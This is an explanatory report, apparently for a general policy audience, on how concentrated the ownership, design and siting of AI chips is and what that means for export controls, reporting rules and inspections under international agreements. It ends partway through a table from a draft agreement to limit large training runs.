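# Market concentration among AI compute providers and its effect on governance and monitoring

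## How AI computing power is supplied and why governments try to govern it

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centers. A handful of companies design and manufacture these chips, and a somewhat larger group owns most of them. Compute governance is the use of rules about chips, data centers and cloud services (which rent out computers over the internet) to monitor, steer or limit AI development. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such rules depend on private companies, which keep the sales records, run the data centers and can cut off customers. The number and size of those companies therefore affect whether a government can inspect AI computing, check that others follow a rule, and act when they don't.

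### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, chips set these numbers by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring how far its output is from the target, and adjusting the numbers slightly. Engineers count this work in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

Inference means running a finished model on an input, such as a question, to compute an output. One answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but popular services produce a great many answers. By 2024 most AI compute already went to inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the first full statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute for research and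 training and half for serving users.

A large training run is hard to hide because it ties together thousands of chips on one job. But a trained model is a file, and someone who copies or steals it can run it on relatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that nobody could reliably find every copy in use, so they want governments to watch the development of the most powerful models as well as their deployment.

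### The route of one chip

The California company Nvidia designs AI chips such as the H100, launched in 2022, but owns no factory to make them. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. TSMC or a specialist packaging and testing firm then joins each chip to fast memory and checks that it works.

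A server maker then mounts several chips in one machine with their power supply and network links. Nvidia often records its sale when the server maker takes delivery, so a chip can count as sold well before it computes anything. The server goes to a data center, a building with heavy power and cooling equipment that can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. The server's owner may use it for its own work, but the leading independent AI developers more often rent servers from a cloud provider. Several governments can have some control over the same chip along the way. In Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, says of AI hardware in general that the design know-how, the chipmaking machine and the shipping port can all be in different countries.

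Data centers hold many types of chip, so analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses the H100-equivalent:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"8-bit" refers to how much memory each number in the calculation takes up. For chips that cannot work at that precision, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure. Google's seventh-generation TPU, which Google designed itself, performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical capacity and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect what a cluster can do. In practice, no operator keeps every chip at its peak all the time.

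### Making, owning, hosting and using

Four different companies can make, own, host, and use the same AI chip. The maker designs or manufactures it, the owner holds title to it, the host operates the data center where it runs, and the user chooses which computations it performs.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents of computing power and its competitor Anthropic about 1.19 million, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both owned very little of it. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and now also rents from SpaceX. Both developers have reportedly taken an interest in buying their own chips, so this split between owners and users may not last.

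Google fills nearly every role in the supply of AI compute. It designs TPUs (other firms manufacture them), owns and hosts an enormous stock of chips, and divides the capacity between its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its own products such as search and advertising, and cloud customers, who include Anthropic, a direct competitor. It also rents capacity from SpaceX. Largely because Google does not publish how it divides this capacity, Epoch AI can only estimate that DeepMind was using between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. When OpenAI rents a cluster, the supplier also has a contract, invoices and usage records, but Google holds all such records of DeepMind's use of its chips.

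Real arrangements are messier still. Outside investors own part of some data centers that people attribute to a single AI company, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud firms and then rents them onward. US regulators noticed this early. A rule of January 2025 recognised that one company may own the building, another guard it, another own the chips, another handle the cybersecurity and yet another have the use of the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). (The US government never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.)

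A rule that covers one of these roles can miss the others. American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department had advised that a firm selling computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, so export law did not cover the service, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented computing capacity to Chinese firms from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

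The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone who knowingly sends covered chips to a data center, wherever it is, now needs a licence if the data center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. A foreign data center also needs authorization if it starts serving such customers with chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

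### Why hardware looks governable

Sastry and colleagues credit T. Hwang with raising compute's importance for governance in 2018, though Hwang covered it in less detail. They begin their own argument by rating four inputs to AI development (data, algorithms, skilled people and compute) on four properties. They rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any.

Training and running advanced models at scale is detectable because it takes thousands of chips, and the buildings that house them draw a lot of power and need permits. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts, the class that leading developers used. But a satellite image of a data center doesn't show what work is being done inside, so an inspector needs the operator's cooperation to find out. An owner could also hide chips underground or inside another industrial site.

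Chips are excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using them. A chip does one job at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off a user, for example by unplugging it. Ideas are much harder to withhold, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. But a chip holder's power to exclude users helps a regulator only as far as the regulator can control the holder, and smugglers can move chips out of the regulator's reach.

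Because compute can be measured, a law can set numerical limits on it. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That equals roughly 750 H100s at full power, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster's computing capacity also sets a minimum time for a training run of a given size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second and on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the first threshold would need at least 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days without a pause, to train a model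 at the second. Real runs take longer because chips rarely reach their peak performance.

The remaining property is a supply chain with very few suppliers at several steps. Unlike the other properties, which concern hardware, this one describes a market, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it could change. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, however, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. This concentration makes monitoring much more practical, because although anyone can count chips in principle, counting them is far easier at one factory than at fifty.

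There are serious objections, some from the same researchers. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires, so a fixed threshold catches less over time. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, reply that this matters less if the concern is the most capable models of the day, which will still need the most compute as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. That reply fails for dangers that arise at a fixed level of ability, which more and more developers can reach, and for small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took, and a rule strict enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Monitoring can also expose private or commercial data, and officials and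 companies can abuse control over compute. Heim and colleagues also warn that several of the nineteen people who wrote the 2024 paper worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

### The main kinds of rule

Export controls ban sales of chips or chipmaking machines to certain countries or companies, or require a licence for them. Reporting thresholds require developers or data center owners to notify the government when a training run or cluster passes a set size. The EU's AI Act set its threshold for extra duties on developers at 10^25 operations (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*). Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require providers to establish who their customers are and, sometimes, report them. Inspections under an agreement would let outsiders check whether a country's chips and data centers match what its government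 has promised.

Only that kind of inspection needs an international agreement. The United States can apply its laws to a data center in Malaysia because the chips there were made with American technology. It has no comparable way to make China declare the chips that Huawei designs, and China cannot make the United States open its own data centers. An agreement could require both sides to disclose such information and provide for verification, meaning checks against evidence that the other side cannot easily falsify. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips as one possible tool and point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already regulates the ingredients of a dangerous technology.

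No general agreement on compute exists as of early December 2026. In September the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on further dialogue, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The channel was not yet working by mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). The supply chain accord commits the United States and nine partners, but not China, to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and disruption. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of the reported terms requires a country to declare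 its chips or let anyone else count them.

### The firms that rules rely on

A compliance-relevant firm is one whose records or actions a rule on compute relies on. Most of the duties below come from the November 2026 rule. The duty for testing laboratories comes from a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026), and the duty for AI developers comes from the revoked Biden order.

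| Kind of firm | What a rule relies on it to do |
|---|---|
| Makers of chipmaking machines | Withhold machines from factories in restricted countries |
| Chip designers | Qualify as approved or authorized, so that factories may ship their chips |
| Chip factories, packaging and testing firms | Screen designers by location and parent company; vouch for what a finished chip can do |
| Testing laboratories | Check each shipment of certain chips before it leaves for China |
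| Server makers and other exporters | Keep records on the data center that receives the chips; report certain sales monthly |
| Data center owners and cloud providers | Find out who owns their customers; get a licence before serving restricted ones |
| AI developers | Report large training runs and the results of safety tests |

An agreement with inspections would probably add independent auditors. The duties of some firms on the list may also grow soon under three US bills that are not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders cleared the bills in early December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence act. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three, said one aim is to tag every chip that leaves the country so that officials can tell where it goes.

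Under the November rule, a chip factory needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips for any designer without approved or authorized status, and designers from many countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A single manufacturer can therefore stop a foreign company's product by refusing to ship it.

A regulator who needs records from ten firms has less work than one who needs them from a thousand, and can get to know each firm well. But each firm knows its own business better than the regulator does, and the regulator cannot easily replace a firm that makes mistakes or refuses to help. Having few firms that matter for compliance could therefore make oversight easier, weaker, or both.

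## How concentrated the supply is

How concentrated AI computing power looks depends on what one counts. Nvidia designed more than 60% of it, and five companies own about 70%. But those companies spread their chips across many data centers, and no AI developer uses more than about 15% of the world's total. Each measure matters to a different part of a government's work, so it helps to know how analysts produce the numbers and how reliable they are.

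### Top-five share, HHI and numbers-equivalent

The top-five share is the combined percentage of a market held by its five largest firms. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the five compare in size. For example, the top-five share is 70% if each of the five holds 14%, and also if one holds 66% and the other four hold 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) tells these two markets apart. It is the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares:

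HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. If tiny firms make up the remaining 30%, the market with five equal firms scores 5 × 14² = 980, and the market with one giant scores 66² + 4 × 1² = 4,360. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, a threshold they lowered in 2023 from 2,500.

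Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the numbers-equivalent, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. This is about ten for the market with five equal firms and their tiny rivals, and 2.3 for the market with one giant.

The owners of AI chips at the end of 2025 make a good worked example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's stock at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The five hyperscalers together own 71%, according to Epoch AI, so Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have 46% between them, or 11.5% each on average. Meta, with 2.3 million out of about 20 million, is almost exactly at that average. If all four were, the sum would be:

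25² + (4 × 11.5²) = 625 + 529 = 1,154

CoreWeave has 4.3% of the total and adds about 18 points. xAI, an AI developer that SpaceX now owns, has 2.8% and adds about 8. These bring the sum to 1,180, and 10,000 ÷ 1,180 is about 8.5.

An even split gives the lowest possible score, and the real score is higher because Oracle owns less than the other four. But no split could raise it much. If Microsoft owned as much as Google, Amazon had the 9.5% left over and Oracle had nothing, the score would still be about 1,500. The remaining owners, each probably smaller than CoreWeave, could add at most another 100. Ownership of AI compute therefore scores below 1,800, which makes it about as concentrated as a market with six to nine equal owners.

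### Where the ownership figures come from

No public register lists who owns AI chips. Epoch AI uses the chip sellers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips of each type they sold, then divides those chips among owners. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign because both companies kept theirs through 2025.

Nvidia's chips are harder to attribute to individual buyers. Nvidia says that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data center revenue, but it doesn't publish each company's share. Epoch AI therefore relies on financial analysts, who estimate that Microsoft accounts for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data center products made up about 88% of that total in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was about 19 ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21%. Epoch AI then raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6% because they pay less per chip than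 other customers.

Companies' reported spending is a useful check on these estimates. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen while Meta was rushing to build AI data centers. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI based its estimate on electricity use. The company reported adding 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or about 1,470 watts per chip including the surrounding equipment. Assuming similar ratios for newer chips, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave's 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, plus some chips awaiting installation, amounted to about 852,000 H100-equivalents.

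The biggest weakness of the result is its "Other" category, which holds roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. It includes dozens of smaller cloud firms, research laboratories, companies that buy chips for themselves, and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the United States promote. These groups overlap, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally. It credits all of Colossus 2, a giant data center in Tennessee, to xAI, although outside investors own part of it, and it warns readers not to use the dataset to determine a company's assets. The counts leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves because, according to Epoch AI, both programs are small next to Google's and Amazon's.

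Epoch AI (2026) also revises its figures. In April 2026 it found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. An error of that size can move the top-five share from 71% to just under 68%. The rise from 63% at the start of 2024 is larger, so it is probably real, but a difference of two or three points between quarters is too small to rely on.

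The trend since the end of 2025 is less clear. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the hyperscalers' share of that quarter's data center sales to 53%. But Google's chip program has sped up sharply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which sells Google their jointly designed TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about half of Google's total TPU capacity at the end of 2025. Google will not own all of these chips. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom, and Epoch AI expected it to end up with 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026 if forecasts held.

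### Five counts of the same chips

The table below gives the HHI for five ways of dividing up the world's AI compute. The scores marked "at least" include only the shares that analysts have estimated, so the true scores are somewhat higher.

| Counted by | Largest holders | HHI | Numbers-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, 2025 | Nvidia, over 60% | at least 4,000 | 2.5 or fewer |
| Owner, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | 1,180 to 1,600 | 6 to 9 |
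| Country where chips end up, 2022 to mid-2026 | United States, about 72% | at least 5,300 | under 2 |
| Data center site, September 2026 | 86 sites, about 44% together | at least 23 | 440 or fewer |
| AI developer, end of 2025 | OpenAI, about 11% | at least 330 | 31 or fewer |

**Designers.** Nvidia supplies more than 60% of global AI compute and Google's TPUs about 20%, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of a yearly report from Stanford University. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at over 80%. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Google kept its TPUs for its own data centers, so they hardly show up in a count of sales.

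Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI tracks where chips go using customs records and domestic production figures. The American share of new compute has grown from 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports the same dataset.

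Epoch AI counts buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers. It finds data centers through satellite images and building permits, and sometimes by luck, as when its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio. The project began with 13 large American sites that held about 15% of the AI compute delivered by then (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). It covered more than 60 sites and about 27% of deployed compute in July 2026 (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*), and 86 sites and 44% by mid-September (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

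Nobody can build that much in two months, so most of the increase must have come from better searching. The number of known sites therefore depends on how hard researchers look as well as on how concentrated the chips are. By 3 December, the estimated share of the world's AI compute at known sites had reached 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the sites with its separate estimate of all chips sold.

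The research firm Synergy counted 1,360 data centers operated by hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*. Those sites made up 48% of the world's data center capacity, including capacity for ordinary websites, databases and file storage, and Synergy expects nearly 800 more. Synergy's count is far larger than Epoch AI's 86 sites, which all have a lot of AI hardware, while many of Synergy's may have little or none. Synergy also found that hyperscalers lease about 40% of their capacity from others, so an inspector who wants to enter a hyperscaler's data center may also have to deal with a landlord.

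**Developers.** Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five AI developers with the most of it were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
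| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Like DeepMind's, Meta's interval is wide because the parent company doesn't publish how it divides its chips. OpenAI's is narrower because it has disclosed the total electrical power of the data centers it uses.

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), buyers had received about 20 million by then, but perhaps only 16 million were running, since installation takes time. On that basis, the five were using about 38% of the world's working AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, to systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, and to uses that nobody has measured well.

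These shares can shift faster than ownership, because a rental contract moves compute from one developer to another without any chips being sold. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. In an Epoch AI illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and theirs grew a third faster than the world total, they would have 40% within two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and such growth would need enormously more spending on chips, but it suggests that the developer count could look very different by 2030.

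### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, even though most of them use Epoch AI's data. The lowest comes from Epoch AI's ownership dataset, in which Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure includes Huawei chips and chips that Nvidia and AMD sold legally, but not smuggled chips, which Epoch AI now estimates separately and which might be a third of China's total. It also excludes chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, because the dataset counts rented chips as their owner's.

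The 10% figure covers a longer period and describes where chips ended up. Customs records can also include hardware that no company reports selling to China. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they were less powerful on average and made up under 10% of the computing power.

MUFG puts the US share of AI compute at 75% and China's at 15%, citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) has published figures on AI clusters (large groups of linked chips) and cautions that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds. A share of known clusters depends on how many clusters researchers have found in each country, so it can be higher or lower than a share of all chips sold.

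ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and an independent team reached nearly the same number. ChinaTalk was still confident only to within a factor of ten, because of smuggling and the unknown amount of computing power that Chinese companies use remotely. This uncertainty is a problem for an agreement between governments, because China's compute is the hardest to estimate and is also what American negotiators would most want to check.

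### Chokepoints further up the supply chain

The owners of chips are a fairly mixed group compared with the firms that make them. Piyush Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, calculated the HHI for each step in the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives these scores, mostly from 2025 market data:

| Step | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
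| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips | Largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

Cloud services score below 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the level above which US regulators consider a market highly concentrated, while packaging and lithography score at or near the maximum of 10,000. Akimitsu argues that American competition law can't reach foreign firms like ASML and TSMC. Governments instead compete over those stages of the supply chain with export controls and subsidies.

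The cloud score of 1,410 counts only Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Synergy put at 29%, 20% and 13% of cloud revenue in late 2025 (29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410). Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source names, so the score leaves out the remaining 38% or so of the market. The omission probably matters little, since the fourth-largest firm, Alibaba, is only about a quarter of Google's size, and firms no larger than that could add at most about 125 points.

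The more serious problem is that cloud revenue doesn't show who controls AI compute. It includes ordinary web hosting and data storage, and it leaves out Meta, which owns over a tenth of the world's AI chips but had no cloud business in early 2026. Amazon leads in cloud revenue, but Google has the most AI chips. Akimitsu labels the cloud figure as a stand-in for installed computing capacity.

Akimitsu also scores minerals on this scale. Gallium, a metal that some chips need, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99% of it. That score treats China as one supplier, but several Chinese companies could be competing, so it isn't strictly comparable to the lithography score. The gallium score is still worrying because the Chinese government can act as one supplier, as it did when it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

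Counting relationships gives a very different result. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents about 36 AI model companies and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Most of the other five had sources that were no longer available.

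They then calculated an HHI using each company's share of all the relationships. For computing and hardware it was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 540 on the usual 10,000-point scale, which is what about 18 companies with equal shares would produce. This was higher than the scores for data, models or investment, but far below Akimitsu's scores for packaging and lithography.

Cen and colleagues' dataset counts a small pilot project as much as an order for billions of dollars' worth of chips. For example, TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it ranks only eighth in computing, behind Intel and AMD, by its links to companies outside its own cluster in the network. This is because it has relatively few customers, even though they can't do without it. Cen and colleagues say that weighting shares by revenue would probably give a higher concentration score. The dataset is better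 suited to tracing who depends on whom than to measuring market share.

### Why a high score isn't proof of market power

Market power is a firm's ability to charge more or offer worse terms without losing its customers. A high HHI makes market power more likely but doesn't prove it. Akimitsu reviews a long argument among economists on this point, and one objection is that a firm can grow large because it is better or cheaper than its rivals. If customers could switch easily, such a firm would lose them as soon as it raised prices. Even in a market with eight suppliers, a customer can be stuck with one if its software runs only on that supplier's products or it has signed a long contract.

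The score also depends on how the market is defined. The five developers in the table above score about 330 if the market is all working AI compute. If the market is only the compute that those five use, the same estimates give about 2,220, well over the 1,800 threshold. The right definition depends on what a customer could realistically use instead, which may differ between a startup that needs a few chips and a laboratory that needs a hundred thousand linked together.

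Akimitsu argues that this is less of a problem for steps such as lithography, where chipmakers have no substitute at all. That seems right, but a supplier's power over such a step may not be visible in prices. Doubling the price of an input that makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost raises that cost by only about 0.1%, but if the supplier stops selling the input, nobody can make the chip. Governments usually care most about the ability to cut off supply, which the HHI measures only indirectly.

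### Which count fits which task

Laws that impose duties, such as reporting large clusters or checking customers, need an identifiable company that a court can punish, so the count by owner is the most useful one for them. A rule that bound the five largest hyperscalers would have covered about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and adding CoreWeave and xAI would have raised that to about 78%. Each additional firm would add little.

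Inspectors who visit data centers have to plan by site, and a single owner may have chips in dozens of places. The 86 largest known sites hold less than half of all AI compute on the central estimate. A modest agency could send a team to each of these sites, though this would be a serious undertaking. Reaching the rest of the compute would be much harder because there is no public list of its locations.

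Treaties bind governments, so negotiators need figures by country. The United States and China together received about 82% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, so an agreement between the two could cover most of it. However, American companies own many data centers abroad, and a treaty would have to settle whether an American company's site in Malaysia falls under the commitments of the United States, Malaysia, or both.

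Nvidia and Google together account for about 80% of AI compute, so chip designers are the natural place to start a record of new chips as they leave the factory. Rules on large training runs apply to developers, for whom outside estimates of compute are weakest. A government that needed to know how much compute Google DeepMind uses, for example, would have to ask Google.

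## Inspection when a few firms own most of the chips

The main argument that concentration helps governments is that it makes inspection easier. A few companies own most AI compute, so a government that wants to check it has few companies to license and audit, and few places to visit. Inspectors with limited staff and time can therefore check a larger share of the world's AI compute (their coverage) than they could if thousands of companies owned it.

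Licences and audits apply to companies, so they take less work when a few companies own most of the chips. Five companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute. An auditor could account for most of the total from a desk by comparing those companies' chip lists with the chip sellers' records.

Inspectors have to visit buildings, and one company can have hundreds of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner but had found the buildings for only 15% of the total. By September 2026, Epoch AI had raised the share with known buildings to about 44%, which still left many chips with a known owner but an unknown address. A government could order the owners to supply the addresses, which would be quicker with five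 owners than with five thousand, but it would then have to check that the lists were complete.

### The chance of a visit

If inspectors choose k sites at random each year from a list of N, the chance that they visit any given site that year is k/N.

If inspectors visit 50 sites a year, chosen at random from a list of 60, about as many as Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, each site has a 50/60, or 83%, chance of a visit that year. If the list has 1,360 sites, which is Synergy's count of hyperscaler data centers, the chance is 3.7% in one year and 1 − (1 − 50/1,360)⁵, or 17%, over five years. These chances would be the same even if a handful of companies owned every site on either list, because the formula uses only the number of visits, sites and years.

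*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to check satellites for nuclear warheads, compares this to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. The study also accounts for the probability that an inspector who reaches the right satellite recognises the warhead. For data centers that probability may be well below one, because nobody can tell what a server is computing by looking at it. If a visit exposes a violation only half the time, the 83% falls to about 42%.

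The share of compute that inspectors can check depends on the completeness of their site list as well as the number of visits. Epoch AI's September 2026 list had 86 sites, which held 44% of the world's AI compute. Visiting 50 of them at random would give each site a 58% chance of inspection, so inspectors would check on average about 26% of the world's AI compute (0.58 × 44%). Visiting the 50 largest sites would cover more compute, but the other 36 would never be inspected.

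A violator can also split a job among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a training run that needs 100,000 chips and uses twenty data centers with 5,000 each. Fifty visits to the list of 60 sites would leave only ten unvisited, so inspectors would enter at least ten of the twenty. With the list of 1,360, they would have about a 53% chance of entering at least one. Splitting the work makes inspectors more likely to visit a site involved in the run, but this only helps them if all twenty sites are on the list and they can recognise a fragment of a forbidden run.

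### When the violator chooses the site

These figures are based on the assumption that a violation is equally likely at every site, but a government or company that intended to break an agreement would choose its site carefully.

Suppose that inspectors visit the 40 largest of 60 sites every year and make their other ten visits to the remaining 20. The average chance of a visit is 83%. If the 40 largest sites hold 90% of the compute, inspections cover an average of 95% of it. But a violator who uses one of the 20 smaller sites has only a 50% chance of being visited, and one who uses an unlisted site has none.

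*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to whole inspection systems. Inspectors have to check that owners describe their computing truthfully, that the work they describe follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no hidden clusters exist. A violator will cheat wherever the checks are weakest, so the system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest check. The paper adds that this rule of thumb ignores violators who combine small violations of several kinds.

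Covering most chips by inspecting a few firms is a much weaker safeguard if the remaining chips are enough for a large training run. If inspectors check 95% of 20 million H100-equivalents perfectly, the remaining 5% is a million, ten times what Scher and Thiergart's twenty-site training run would need.

High coverage is still valuable if only very large amounts of compute are dangerous, because the leftover chips can't do much harm. That condition becomes harder to meet as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. An inspection plan that could safely ignore small sites one year might not be able to two years later.

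### A draft agreement that would move the chips

Governments could also reduce the number of sites to inspect, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. In their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22.

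Article V would give each government 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within its borders into facilities that it has declared to the coalition's technical body. The government would then have to update its list of chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would need physical access, which might mean being able to reach every cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. If a country kept its chips at too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to use fewer sites.

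Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. At half their peak speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. If the limit on chips outside declared facilities were higher than sixteen, people could train forbidden models there in a practical amount of time.

Ordinary inspection is hopeless with such a low limit unless somebody moves the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. Many of these buildings hold no AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which ones do. A cluster of 17 chips would also fit in a much smaller room. If inspectors made 50 visits among 30,000 sites, they would have a 0.17% chance of reaching any given one.

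The proposal by Scher and colleagues allows the number of chip owners to stay the same. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep the same owners, as long as they accepted monitoring. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy chips from owners who would rather sell, or offer cheap electricity to those who cooperate.

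The existing chips would be the hardest part, because nobody has kept track of them all. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues propose to start with the largest clusters:

| Deadline | Clusters that authorities should have found and begun to monitor |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
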